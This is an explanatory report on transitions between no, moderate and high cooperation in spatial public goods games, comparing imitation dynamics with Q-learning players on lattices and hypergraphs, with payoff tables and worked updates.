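# Transitions between no, moderate and high cooperation in spatial public goods games

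## What are the spatial public goods game, the synergy factor and a transition in cooperation?

A public goods game is a model in game theory in which each player can contribute to something that benefits everyone in the group, whether they contributed or not. Experimenters run it with volunteers for real money, and theorists use it to study problems such as the upkeep of shared resources and the control of epidemics. In the spatial version, players sit on a grid, play only with those near them, and adjust their behaviour from round to round. Researchers vary the synergy factor, the number by which contributions are multiplied before the group shares them, and track the cooperation level, the fraction of all choices that are contributions.

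As the synergy factor increases, the cooperation level can stay close to zero over a long range and then rise sharply within a narrow one, much as a metal becomes magnetic when it cools past a certain temperature. Physicists have studied the game with the tools they built for magnets and fluids. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a model whose players learn from experience and found two such rises, which separate regimes of no, moderate and high cooperation.

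### The game and its payoffs

Take a single group of $G$ players. Each decides whether to pay one unit into a common pool. Those who pay are contributors and those who do not are free-riders. The pool grows by the synergy factor $r$, and every member receives an equal share of the result, free-riders included. If $n$ members contribute, a player's payoff is

$$\Pi = \frac{r\,n}{G} - a,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a contributor and 0 for a free-rider. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a long review of the field, treat this game as the baseline to which researchers add punishment, reward and other complications.

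Suppose five players form a group and $r = 3$. Three of the other four contribute. A player who joins them makes four contributors, so the pool grows to 12 units, each share is 2.4, and after paying one unit the player keeps 1.4. By free-riding the same player would get a share of 9 units, which is 1.8, and pay nothing. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Other members who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
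|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Free-riding earns 0.4 more in every row, because each unit a player contributes becomes three units, of which only 0.6 comes back to that player, whatever the others do. A player who cares only about this round's payoff should therefore free-ride. But if all five free-ride, each gets nothing, while each would have received 2 if all five had contributed.

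The conflict exists only when $r$ is between 1 and $G$. Contributing one unit changes a player's own payoff by $r/G - 1$ and the group's total payoff by $r - 1$, so in this range a contribution harms the contributor but benefits the group. When $r$ is below 1, the pool shrinks and a contribution harms both, so nobody has a reason to make one. When $r$ exceeds $G$, contributors get back more than they put in, so even a selfish player contributes.

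### Two meanings of "synergy factor"

The quantity $r/G$ appears so often that many researchers give it its own symbol, $\hat r$. It is what a player gets back from each unit contributed. In groups of five,

$$\hat r = \frac{r}{5}, \qquad r = 5\,\hat r,$$

so the example with $r = 3$ has $\hat r = 0.6$, and the dilemma covers the range of $\hat r$ from 1/5 to 1.

The literature uses the name "synergy factor" for both $r$ and $\hat r$. Javarone and Battiston (2018), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, use it for $r$, as does *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023), while Li and colleagues use it for $\hat r$. This report follows Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, and calls $r$ the synergy factor and $\hat r$ the reduced synergy factor. The symbols also vary.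 Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, write $R$ for the synergy factor and $r$ for the reduced one. The synergy factor is also called the "multiplication factor" or "enhancement factor".

Readers can usually tell from the size of an unexplained value whether it is $r$ or $\hat r$. A "synergy factor of 0.8" has to be $\hat r$, since $r = 0.8$ would mean the pool loses a fifth of what people put in. In a group of five, $\hat r = 0.8$ corresponds to $r = 4$.

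Dividing the synergy factor $r$ by group size makes a player's own return on a contribution comparable between groups of different sizes, but not the group's total return. At $\hat r = 0.3$, a group of five has $r = 1.5$ and faces a dilemma, because a contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. A group of three has $r = 0.9$, so a contribution also leaves the group as a whole worse off.

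### Overlapping groups on a lattice

In the spatial game, one player occupies each site of a square grid with $L$ rows and $L$ columns. The grid's right edge joins its left and its top joins its bottom, so every player has exactly four nearest neighbours.

Each player forms a group with these four neighbours. That player is the initiator of the group's game, and the four neighbours are participants. Since every neighbour also initiates a game in their own group, each player belongs to five groups, once as initiator and four times as participant. A lattice of 900 players has 900 groups and 4,500 places in them.

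The groups overlap heavily. Two players side by side meet in two groups, the ones centred on each of them. Two players who touch only diagonally also meet in two groups, centred on the two neighbours they share. Players two steps apart in a straight line meet in one. A player's five games therefore involve twelve other players, only four of whom are neighbours on the grid.

A drawing of the grid with lines between neighbours does not show these groups, and it would look the same if the population played only in pairs. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues raise this objection to ordinary networks in general, because lines that each connect two players do not specify who belongs to a group. They propose a hypergraph instead, a network whose links, called hyperedges, can each join any number of members. Here each hyperedge is one group of five. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent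 impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, ran pairwise games and five-player games on the same square lattice and found that the two populations responded differently to random errors in imitation. They traced this to the indirect links between players who share a group without being neighbours.

Models also differ in how many decisions a player makes. Under imitation, a player normally has one strategy and uses it in all five groups. In the model of Li and colleagues, a player chooses separately in each group and can contribute in one while free-riding in another, so it is safer to define the cooperation level as the fraction of choices that are cooperative than as the fraction of players who cooperate. The two fractions are equal when every player has a single strategy.

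### Imitation: the Fermi rule

With the payoffs fixed, a model needs a rule by which players change what they do. The older approach is imitation. A computer picks a player $i$ and one of its neighbours $j$ at random, works out what each has earned in its five groups, and lets $i$ copy the strategy of $j$ with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left[(\Pi_i - \Pi_j)/K\right]}.$$

Researchers call this the Fermi rule because the formula has the same form as one that Enrico Fermi and Paul Dirac used for electrons. The parameter $K$ measures noise. With $K = 0.5$, a common choice, player $i$ copies a neighbour who earned one unit more with probability 0.88 and a neighbour who earned one unit less with probability 0.12. If the two earned the same, the probability is one half. As $K$ approaches zero, the probability of copying approaches one for a neighbour who earned more and zero for a neighbour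 who earned less. As $K$ grows without limit, the probability approaches one half regardless of the payoffs.

Values of $K$ from different papers are not always comparable. Perc and colleagues add a player's payoffs from the five groups, while *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* averages them. Adding makes payoff differences five times as large, so $K = 0.5$ in a model that adds corresponds to $K = 0.1$ in one that averages.

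Under pure imitation, a player can only copy behaviour that some neighbour already shows, which becomes important near a transition. Once the last contributor has switched to free-riding, nobody can start contributing again. Likewise, once everyone contributes, nobody can start free-riding. Physicists call these two configurations absorbing states because the population can enter them but never leave.

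### Learning from experience: the Q-learning update

Imitators need to know what their neighbours earn, but players who use Q-learning don't, because they learn from the consequences of their own actions. Chris Watkins introduced the method in 1989 for single decision-makers, and it is now a standard tool of machine learning.

The player keeps a table. Each row is a state, meaning the situation that the player takes into account when choosing, and each column is an action, here contributing or free-riding. In a self-regarding model the state is only the player's own last action. In an other-regarding model it also includes what the others did. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting the immediate payoff and everything that is likely to follow. In each round the player looks up the row for its present state and takes the action with the higher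 entry, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. When the round is over it corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\Pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the payoff of the round, $s'$ is the new state, and the maximum is the best entry in the row for $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much new experience changes the old estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes a payoff $k$ rounds ahead count $\gamma^k$ times as much as the same payoff now. Li and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ unless they say otherwise. With that discount factor, a payoff of 2 in every round forever has a total value of 20.

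One update, with these settings and the payoffs from the example above, goes as follows. A player contributes alongside three others and earns 1.4. Its entry for contributing in that state was 10, and the best entry for the state it now finds itself in is 12. The bracket comes to $1.4 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.2$. The new entry is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 12.2 = 10.22.$$

The estimate has moved a tenth of the way from 10 towards 12.2.

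Suppose instead that the player had free-ridden and earned 1.8, but that the others then contributed less, so the best entry for the following state was only 8. The bracket would have been $1.8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 9.0$. Free-riding earns 0.4 more than contributing in the round itself, but its total is 3.2 lower once future rewards are included. These numbers are invented, but in general a learner with a large $\gamma$ can come to prefer contributing even where $\hat r$ is below 1, provided that its contributions tend to lead to better situations, an effect that the payoff table for a single round does not include.

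Exploration also keeps the population from getting stuck, as it can under pure imitation. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, half of all random picks fall on the action that the player's table favours less, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a player takes that action in one choice out of 200. That is about 22 of the 4,500 choices that 900 players make in a round. Even when every player's table favours free-riding, the cooperation level is still about 0.005, so "no cooperation" in such a model means that only accidental contributions remain.

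### What counts as a transition

An order parameter is a quantity whose value distinguishes one phase of a system from another. For a magnet it is the magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms' magnetic moments point the same way. For the public goods game it is usually the cooperation level. Javarone and Battiston give each contributor the value +1 and each free-rider −1, as in a textbook model of a magnet. If $M$ is the average of these values, the fraction of contributors is $(M+1)/2$. In the game, $\hat r$ plays the role that temperature plays for the magnet.

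At a discontinuous transition, the order parameter jumps. This happens in the game when the population has no spatial structure and groups form at random. Perc and colleagues note that if players copy those who earn more, everybody free-rides when $r$ is below $G$ and everybody contributes when it is above. The cooperation level therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at $\hat r = 1$, with no stable value in between.

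In a continuous transition, the order parameter, here the level of cooperation, changes without a jump. It is typically zero up to a threshold and then grows as a power of the distance past it. According to Perc and colleagues, the power is about 0.58 for many models of cooperation on lattices. Because this is less than one, the curve rises vertically from zero at the threshold, which is easy to mistake for a jump on a coarse plot. At one hundredth of a given distance past the threshold, cooperation is already about one fifteenth of its level at the full distance.

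A crossover is a steep rise that is smooth everywhere, so it has no exact threshold, only a region where most of the change happens. The standard example comes from nuclear physics. Matter made of protons and neutrons turns into a soup of quarks and gluons when it is hot enough. *Lattice QCD* (2014) cites calculations which established that, at the quarks' real masses, this change is a crossover and not a phase transition.

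These distinctions apply strictly only to infinitely large systems, as *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains for magnets. All the properties of a magnet in equilibrium follow from a sum with one exponential term for each possible arrangement of its atoms. If the number of atoms is finite, so is the number of terms. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth and positive, so its logarithm is also smooth, and only an infinite sum can produce a jump or a kink. In practice, the curve bends gently for a small magnet and is steeper for a larger one, and a true break appears only in the limit of infinite size. At a meeting in 1937, physicists could not agree whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put the matter to a vote.

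Players who imitate or learn have no energy and no thermal equilibrium, so this proof does not directly apply to them, but system size still matters. Hinrichsen (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, describes an infection spreading on a lattice, where a continuous transition separates survival from extinction in the limit of large systems. Similarly, under the imitation rule, an unlucky run of events can wipe out the last contributors on any finite lattice, even at values of $r$ where they would normally persist. The wait for such a run grows with the lattice, and "contributors survive" has an exact meaning only on an infinite one.

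Simulations near a suspected transition therefore have to be large and long. Perc and colleagues recommend lattices with sides of 400 to 7,200 sites (160,000 to about 52 million players) and waiting times of up to a million rounds before measuring. A steep section of a curve from a single small lattice could be a rounded jump, a continuous transition or a crossover. Li and colleagues call both of their transitions "abrupt", which describes the steepness of the curve and could apply to any of the three.

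## How does cooperation depend on the synergy factor when players imitate their neighbours?

With randomly formed groups, cooperation jumps from 0 to 1 at $r = G$ because contributors and free-riders meet the same mix of co-players on average. Their payoffs therefore differ only by $\hat r - 1$, the net return on a player's own contribution. For this case an equation in Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, gives the rate at which the fraction of contributors, $\rho$, changes:

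$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \rho\,(1-\rho)\,(\hat r - 1).$$

The product $\rho(1-\rho)$ is zero when one strategy is missing. Otherwise, contributors spread if $\hat r > 1$ and free-riders spread if $\hat r < 1$. In groups of five with $r = 4$, the ratio of contributors to free-riders halves every 3.5 units of time. With $r = 6$, it doubles in the same time.

### How clusters protect contributors

On a lattice, players copy their neighbours, so the strategies do not stay mixed. A player who copies a contributor becomes a contributor next to it, and clusters form. Perc and colleagues describe these clusters as compact, with inner members that free-riders cannot reach.

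The payoffs show how much a cluster is worth. Of the twelve others in a player's five games, let $n_1$ be the number of contributors among the eight it meets twice and $n_2$ the number among the four it meets once. Over its five games, a player then earns

$$\Pi = \frac{r}{5}\,(5a + 2n_1 + n_2) - 5a,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a contributor and 0 for a free-rider. The table applies this formula to a contributor and an adjacent free-rider at three kinds of boundary.

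| Position of the contributor | Contributor earns | Adjacent free-rider earns | Contributor earns more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a long straight edge of a cluster | $3.6r - 5$ | $1.4r$ | $r > 2.27$ |
| At the corner of a large square cluster | $2.6r - 5$ | $r$ | $r > 3.13$ |
| Alone among free-riders | $r - 5$ | $0.4r$ | $r > 8.33$ |

At $r = 3$, where contributors would quickly die out in randomly formed groups, a contributor on the straight edge of a cluster earns 5.8 and the free-rider facing it earns 4.2. The free-rider will probably copy the contributor, which makes the cluster grow.

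Straight edges do not last, however, because players switch one at a time and sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less. A free-rider who starts contributing at the edge forms a bump with free-riders on three sides. This new contributor earns less than the two free-riders beside it unless $r$ exceeds 8.33. Ragged edges therefore favour free-riders, and the value of $r$ at which clusters survive has to be found by simulation.

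### The two thresholds on the square lattice

Szolnoki and colleagues ran such simulations on lattices with sides of 400 to 1,600 players, for up to 100,000 rounds. They mapped how two thresholds depend on the noise $K$. Contributors survive above the lower threshold, and free-riders die out above the upper one. For groups of five at $K = 0.5$, later papers by members of the team cite this work for thresholds of 3.74 and 5.49, or $\hat r = 0.748$ and $\hat r = 1.098$. Perc and colleagues state that both transitions are continuous.

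The upper threshold lies above 5, where the dilemma has already ended. Free-riding survives there because imitators compare their earnings with their neighbours' earnings, not with what they could earn by switching. At $r = 5.2$, a single free-rider in a population of contributors earns 20.8. Each adjacent contributor earns only 18.9, because it contributes to every game it plays and shares two of those games with the free-rider. The free-rider would earn 21 by contributing, but its neighbours are likely to copy it because it earns more than they do.

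Imitation thus also produces three phases as $r$ rises: only free-riders survive below the first threshold, both strategies coexist between the thresholds as the cooperation level climbs from 0 to 1, and only contributors survive above the second. Li and colleagues, who use imitation as their benchmark, found three different regimes among learners. Learners keep exploring, so both actions occur in all three regimes, and cooperation rises steeply from one level to another at each threshold.

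### Noise, lattice type and group size

In groups of five on the square lattice, the threshold value of $\hat r$ above which contributors survive falls steadily as noise decreases. Szolnoki and colleagues found that when players meet only in pairs, contributors do best at an intermediate level of noise. At both extremes of noise, the threshold for pairs returns to $\hat r = 1$, its value without the lattice. Moving from pairs to groups of five lowers this threshold and slightly raises the one at which free-riders die out, so contributors and free-riders coexist over a wider range of $\hat r$.

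The same contrast between pairs and groups appeared on a honeycomb lattice, where groups have four members, and on a random network in which everyone has four neighbours. On a triangular lattice, where many of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, less noise helped contributors in pairs as well as in groups of seven. The thresholds shifted with the lattice, but in group games the lower threshold always fell as noise decreased.

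Javarone and Battiston studied much higher noise with 10,000 players on a square lattice. The two thresholds move closer together as $K$ rises and meet at $r = 5$ when $K$ is about 10. At this noise level, the probability that a player copies a neighbour who earned one unit more is only 0.525. Clusters no longer help cooperators, and the lattice behaves like a population with random groups. With still more noise, either strategy could take over across a widening range of $r$ around 5. This range probably reflects the size of the lattice, since chance can outweigh a weak payoff advantage more easily in a small population. Javarone and Battiston also mixed players with $K = 0.5$ into a population that ignored payoffs, and found that about 3% of such players were enough to restore coexistence.

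Group size has a larger effect. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, studied groups of up to 445 players on a square lattice and found that the lower threshold, measured as $\hat r$, fell far below its value for groups of five. With 301 members, it was only slightly above 0.24. In very large groups, however, contributors first spread rapidly, but the few remaining free-riders then earned so much from them that they could take back the whole lattice.

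The drop was largest when players copied only their nearest neighbours but collected payoffs from much larger groups. Even in groups of five, contributors need an $\hat r$ of about 0.91 instead of 0.75 if only the game that a player initiates counts towards its payoff. This may be because ragged edges harm a cluster of contributors more when only one game counts. By the payoff formula, a contributor alone among free-riders then earns one unit less than its neighbours at every value of $r$. A straight edge, however, is easier to defend with one game than with five, since contributors there need only $r > 1.67$.

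### Directed percolation

In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert (2002) examined how contributors disappear. They counted only the game that each player initiates, set $K = 0.1$ and added a small cost of switching. Contributors died out at $r = 4.526$. Just above this value, isolated colonies of contributors moved around, merged, split and sometimes vanished, and new colonies came only from existing ones.

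Directed percolation, the standard model of such a process, describes water seeping down through porous rock. Each channel between neighbouring pores is open with a fixed probability. If that probability is low, every trickle ends at some depth, while above a critical value some water can reach any depth. In the game, depth represents time and a wet pore represents a contributor. An open channel represents a contributor who keeps the strategy or passes it on. A completely dry layer represents a population of free-riders, and all layers below it stay dry.

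Two systems belong to the same universality class when the same exponents describe them near their transitions, even if their detailed rules differ. In two dimensions, directed percolation has the exponent 0.584, which matches the power of about 0.58 found in many models of cooperation. Szabó and Hauert measured $0.55 \pm 0.03$ for contributors. For a version of the game with punishment, *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) reports $0.595 \pm 0.020$ and $0.625 \pm 0.025$ for two transitions.

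Theory predicts this class for a transition when a single quantity describes the order, influence is short-ranged, there is only one stable absorbing state, and there is no additional symmetry, conservation law or frozen irregularity. The imitation game has two absorbing states, all free-riders and all contributors. Near the lower threshold only the first is stable, because a few free-riders entering a population of contributors would spread.

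Games in the directed-percolation class share the same exponents but can have different thresholds for cooperation. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, tested this on triangular lattices with up to 16.8 million players. They compared a game between pairs of neighbours with one in which every small triangle of the lattice was a group of three. They varied the payoff of a lone contributor among free-riders, and cooperation became possible at 0.038 in the pairwise game and 0.262 in the three-player game. They then started each game at its own threshold with one contributor and measured how the chance of survival fell with time. The exponents were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the directed-percolation value of 0.4505, so playing in groups changed the threshold but not the class.

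In *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Rong and Wang (2015) varied the initial fraction of contributors in a two-player game to find when contributors form one connected cluster that spans the lattice. This percolation transition concerns the shape of the clusters, unlike directed percolation, which concerns their survival.

### More strategies, more transitions

With only contributors and free-riders, the lattice has two transitions. Szabó and Hauert added a third strategy, the loner, who stays out of the game and takes a fixed income of 1. Loners outperform free-riders who have nobody to exploit, free-riders exploit contributors, and groups of contributors earn more than loners. This cycle lets all three strategies coexist between $r = 2$ and $r = 4.60$. Contributors can therefore survive at values of $r$ far below the 4.526 they need without loners.

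Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, added contributors who pay to reward other contributors, then varied the size of the reward while holding $r$ fixed. At $r = 2.0$, where ordinary contributors cannot survive alone, they found four continuous transitions. As the reward grew, rewarders first appeared alongside free-riders and then eliminated them. Above a reward of about 0.775, ordinary contributors could survive on the rewards, and free-riders returned to exploit them. At about 0.873, the free-riders died out again.

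There was also a jump at $r = 4.4$. Ordinary contributors and rewarders formed separate clusters among the free-riders, and whichever group took ground from the free-riders faster eventually displaced the other. With a rewarding cost of 0.001, ordinary contributors won when the reward was 0.003 and rewarders won when it was 0.004. Szolnoki and Perc (2013) combined reward and punishment in *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage* and found up to seven successive transitions, but only where rewarding and punishing cost almost nothing.

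A game with two rounds has a similarly long sequence. In Szolnoki and Chen (2021), *Tactical cooperation of defectors in a multi-stage public goods game*, the pool from the first round, multiplied by $r_1$, goes into the second round's pool, which $r_2$ then multiplies before the group shares it. Players can contribute in either round, in both or in neither. With $r_1 = 1.16$, raising $r_2$ leads through six transitions:

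| Value of $r_2$ | Surviving strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 3.226 | Never contribute |
| 3.226 to 3.415 | Never contribute; first round only |
| 3.415 to 4.488 | Never contribute; both rounds |
| 4.488 to 4.676 | Never contribute; first round only; both rounds |
| 4.676 to 5.404 | First round only; both rounds |
| 5.404 to 5.535 | Never contribute; both rounds |
| Above 5.535 | Both rounds |

Both factors multiply a first-round contribution, so the first transition occurs where their product, $1.16 \times 3.226 = 3.74$, reaches the value at which contributors begin to survive in the ordinary game. The transitions at 3.415 and 5.404 are jumps.

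To explain the jump at 3.415, Szolnoki and Chen divided a lattice of 640,000 players into two halves. One half held free-riders and players who contribute in both rounds, and the other held free-riders and players who contribute only in the first round. For 5,000 rounds nobody could copy across the border, and each half settled into a stable mixture. When they opened the border, the mixture with players who contribute only in the first round took over the whole lattice at $r_2 = 3.41$, and the mixture with players who contribute in both rounds took over at $r_2 = 3.42$. Each mixture could persist by itself on both sides of the transition, but a tiny change in $r_2$ reversed the direction in which the border moved and so changed which mixture survived.

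### How two stable states produce a jump

A jump can also occur with only two strategies, if each contribution makes the next one more valuable. Llabrés and colleagues let the $n$-th contributor in a group add $\delta^{\,n-1}$ times as much as the first, so that $r$ now measures the value of the first contribution. In random groups of equal size,

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \rho\,(1-\rho)\left[\hat r\,\bigl(1 + (\delta-1)\rho\bigr)^{G-1} - 1\right].$$

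The expression in square brackets is the average return on a player's own contribution minus its cost. When almost nobody contributes, it equals $\hat r - 1$, so a few contributors can spread once $r$ exceeds $G$, whatever the value of $\delta$. When almost everybody contributes, it is $\hat r\,\delta^{\,G-1} - 1$, and free-riders cannot spread if $r$ exceeds $G/\delta^{\,G-1}$. In groups of five, this gives:

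| $\delta$ | A few contributors spread above | A few free-riders fail to spread above | Between the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $r = 5$ | $r = 12.2$ | Contributors and free-riders coexist |
| 1 | $r = 5$ | $r = 5$ | There is no range between them |
| 1.2 | $r = 5$ | $r = 2.41$ | Either strategy can take over |

When $\delta = 1.2$ and $r = 3.5$, contributing is a disadvantage if contributors make up less than 47% of the population, so they die out. Above 47%, it is an advantage, and they take over. This critical mass shrinks as $r$ rises, to 13% at $r = 4.5$ and to zero at $r = 5$. If a population starts with very few contributors, cooperation therefore stays near zero until $r$ reaches 5, and then the whole population cooperates. If $r$ then falls, cooperation lasts until $r$ reaches 2.41. This dependence on the population's history as well as on $r$ is called hysteresis.

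Both kinds of transition can occur in the same population. If some groups have two members and diminishing returns, while others have three members and increasing returns, cooperation can begin gradually and later jump to its maximum. On the square lattice, *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (2010) used an extreme form of increasing returns, in which a group benefits only if enough of its members contribute. At the best minimum number of contributors, cooperation was well above its level in the ordinary game.

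### Imitation on hypergraphs

Hypergraphs let researchers choose groups freely instead of deriving them from the neighbourhoods of a lattice. Llabrés and colleagues tested pairs and groups of three on hypergraphs with 2,400 players. When every player belonged to the same number of randomly formed groups, the results were close to those for a fully mixed population. They attribute this to the copying rule, under which a player compares itself with one random member of a group. When a few players belonged to far more groups than the rest, cooperation began at a lower $r$, and it spread more easily if the initial contributors were these well-connected players.

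Other rules produce a threshold below $\hat r = 1$ even on random hypergraphs. In Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, players copy the highest earner in a group, and the required $\hat r$ falls as groups grow from two to five members. By contrast, *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) predicts a higher threshold for groups of three than for pairs. The results differ partly because the second paper's threshold is for $r$, which can rise with group size while $r/G$ falls.

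Wei and colleagues also let the synergy factor depend on how many players contribute. Each group switches between a richer and a poorer game, and the probability of playing the richer one is the fraction of contributors raised to a power $\alpha$. In a group of five with one free-rider, this probability is 0.8 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.33 for $\alpha = 5$. A larger $\alpha$ raised the threshold for cooperation, but cooperation then rose more steeply above it. Where contributors were already established, groups without free-riders earned more from the richer game, which reinforced their success. Cooperation collapsed where it was weak, because groups fell back into the poorer game.

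The best-known jump on hypergraphs comes from Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*. They mixed two-player and three-player games among 1,000 players and varied the share of three-player games instead of $r$. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, but in the three-player game a contributor with one contributing partner earned more than a free-rider in the same position. In one setting, only free-riding was stable until three-player games made up a third of the total, when a second stable state appeared with half the population contributing. When half of the games had three players, they calculated that this state had 79% contributors and that a population needed to start with more than 21% to reach it. Free-riding remained stable throughout, so populations that started with too few contributors never reached the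 cooperative state.

Civilini and colleagues presented this as an effect of group interaction. Villegas and Meloni dispute that. In their model, players meet only in pairs but leave short-lived traces of their encounters, which influence later ones. For example, a defector who meets the trace of an encounter between two contributors may start to contribute. The model reproduced the jump and the critical mass, so neither is evidence that people interact in groups. However, they compared the jumps only in populations without local neighbourhoods, and on the lattice they tested only the continuous transition. In a spatial population, a jump occurs where the front between the two states stops moving, as in the two-round game, so it need not occur at the value where the cooperative state first becomes possible.

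## Where do the no, moderate and high cooperation regimes appear when players learn?

Li and colleagues kept the square lattice and its groups of five but replaced imitation with Q-learning. Their players are other-regarding, so each one takes into account how many members of a group contributed in the last round.

### Ten states and one table

A player's state in a group combines its own last action there with the number of the other four members who contributed. Li and colleagues write it as two digits. The state 00 means nobody contributed, 10 means the player contributed alone, and 01 means the player free-rode while one other member contributed. Two actions and five possible counts give ten states. The count does not show which members contributed, so a player cannot respond to a particular neighbour.

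A player's new state also determines its latest payoff in that group, which is $\hat r\,(n+a) - a$ if it took action $a$ and $n$ others contributed. The table gives this payoff at $\hat r = 0.534$ and $\hat r = 0.803$, the two values near which cooperation rises steeply.

| New state | Player's action | Other contributors | Payoff at $\hat r = 0.534$ | Payoff at $\hat r = 0.803$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
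| 00 | Free-ride | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Contribute | 0 | −0.466 | −0.197 |
| 01 | Free-ride | 1 | 0.534 | 0.803 |
| 11 | Contribute | 1 | 0.068 | 0.606 |
| 02 | Free-ride | 2 | 1.068 | 1.606 |
| 12 | Contribute | 2 | 0.602 | 1.409 |
| 03 | Free-ride | 3 | 1.602 | 2.409 |
| 13 | Contribute | 3 | 1.136 | 2.212 |
| 04 | Free-ride | 4 | 2.136 | 3.212 |
| 14 | Contribute | 4 | 1.670 | 3.015 |

At both values, free-riding earns more in the round itself, by 0.466 at the lower one and 0.197 at the higher one.

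Each player uses a single table with ten rows and two columns in all five of its groups, but looks up its state and chooses an action separately in each group.

Only the initiator learns from a game. The four participants also receive their shares, but these do not change their tables. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count payoffs the same way in a related model in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, reasoning that a table entry should measure the value of an action the player actively took.

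A player learns from the game it initiates and applies those lessons in the four games where it is a participant. When it contributes to a neighbour's game, its own table records no gain or loss, but the contribution raises the neighbour's payoff and changes the state that the other members face in the next round. Initiators can learn to prefer contributing if their participants tend to respond to contributions with more contributions.

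### One round of the game

In each round, a program that runs the model goes through these steps:

1. Find every player's state in each of its five groups from the actions of the previous round.
2. For each player and each group, choose the action with the higher entry in the row for that state, or, with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$, choose an action at random.
3. Add up the contributions in each group and work out the initiator's payoff.
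4. Read off the initiator's new state in its own group from the actions just taken.
5. Correct the one entry that the initiator used in its own group, with learning rate $\alpha = 0.1$ and discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$.

Suppose $\hat r = 0.6$ and a player is in state 01 in its own group. In this state, its table has a value of 6.0 for contributing and 5.5 for free-riding, so it contributes. In the group centred on its right-hand neighbour, the same player is in state 00, where free-riding has the higher value, so it free-rides.

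Two of the four participants in its own game also contribute. The player earns $0.6 \times 3 - 1 = 0.8$ and moves to state 12. If the best entry in the row for 12 is 7.0, the corrected entry for contributing in state 01 is

$$0.9 \times 6.0 + 0.1 \times (0.8 + 0.9 \times 7.0) = 6.11.$$

The player will use this new value the next time it is in state 01, in any of its five groups. Its table does not record what it earned in the neighbour's game.

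Zheng and colleagues started their related model by giving each player a random first action and filling the tables with random numbers between 0 and 1.

### The cooperation curve

To measure how cooperation depends on $\hat r$, Li and colleagues discarded the first $10^{10}$ steps of a run and averaged the cooperation level over the next $10^6$. They also mapped average cooperation across the lattice, using $10^8$ steps according to the caption but $10^6$ according to the main text.

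One reason for such long runs is that learners encounter some states only by accident. If every table favours free-riding in every state, each choice is a contribution with probability 0.005. An initiator then sees exactly two of its four participants contribute about once in 6,700 rounds, three about once in 2 million, and all four about once in 1.6 billion. Its estimates for those states hardly change between encounters, so a population can look settled long before its players have learned the value of the rarer states.

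The resulting curve has two steep rises and three regimes:

| Regime | Reduced synergy factor $\hat r$ | Synergy factor $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | Below about 0.534 | Below about 2.67 |
| Moderate cooperation | About 0.534 to 0.803 | About 2.67 to 4.0 |
| High cooperation | Above about 0.803 | Above about 4.0 |

One figure caption gives the first threshold as 0.5332 instead of 0.534, a difference too small to matter here. Li and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for this threshold from the learning parameters. They locate the second threshold by comparing lattices with odd and even side lengths.

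Both thresholds lie within the range of $\hat r$ where the game is a dilemma, but Li and colleagues' example of high cooperation, $\hat r = 1.00$, is the point where the dilemma ends. At this value, contributors get back the whole unit they contributed, so a player's payoff equals the number of other contributors whether or not the player contributes. Contributing then becomes the better choice if the others tend even slightly to respond to contributions.

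At $\hat r = 0.85$, by contrast, each contribution lowers the player's payoff in that round by 0.15. The informative part of the high-cooperation regime is therefore $\hat r$ from 0.803 to 1, where players contribute most of the time against their immediate interest.

### How cooperation changes during a run

In the no-cooperation regime, the cooperation level declines until it is close to zero and stays there. In the moderate regime, it declines at first but then rebounds. In the high-cooperation regime, it barely declines.

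One would expect an early decline from the update rule. If table entries start near zero, they at first contain little information about future payoffs. For example, if a player earns 1 in every round and always returns to the same state, the correct value of its action is 10, but each update closes only 1% of the remaining gap, so the entry needs about 69 updates to get halfway. Meanwhile, the immediate advantage of free-riding strongly influences which entry is higher.

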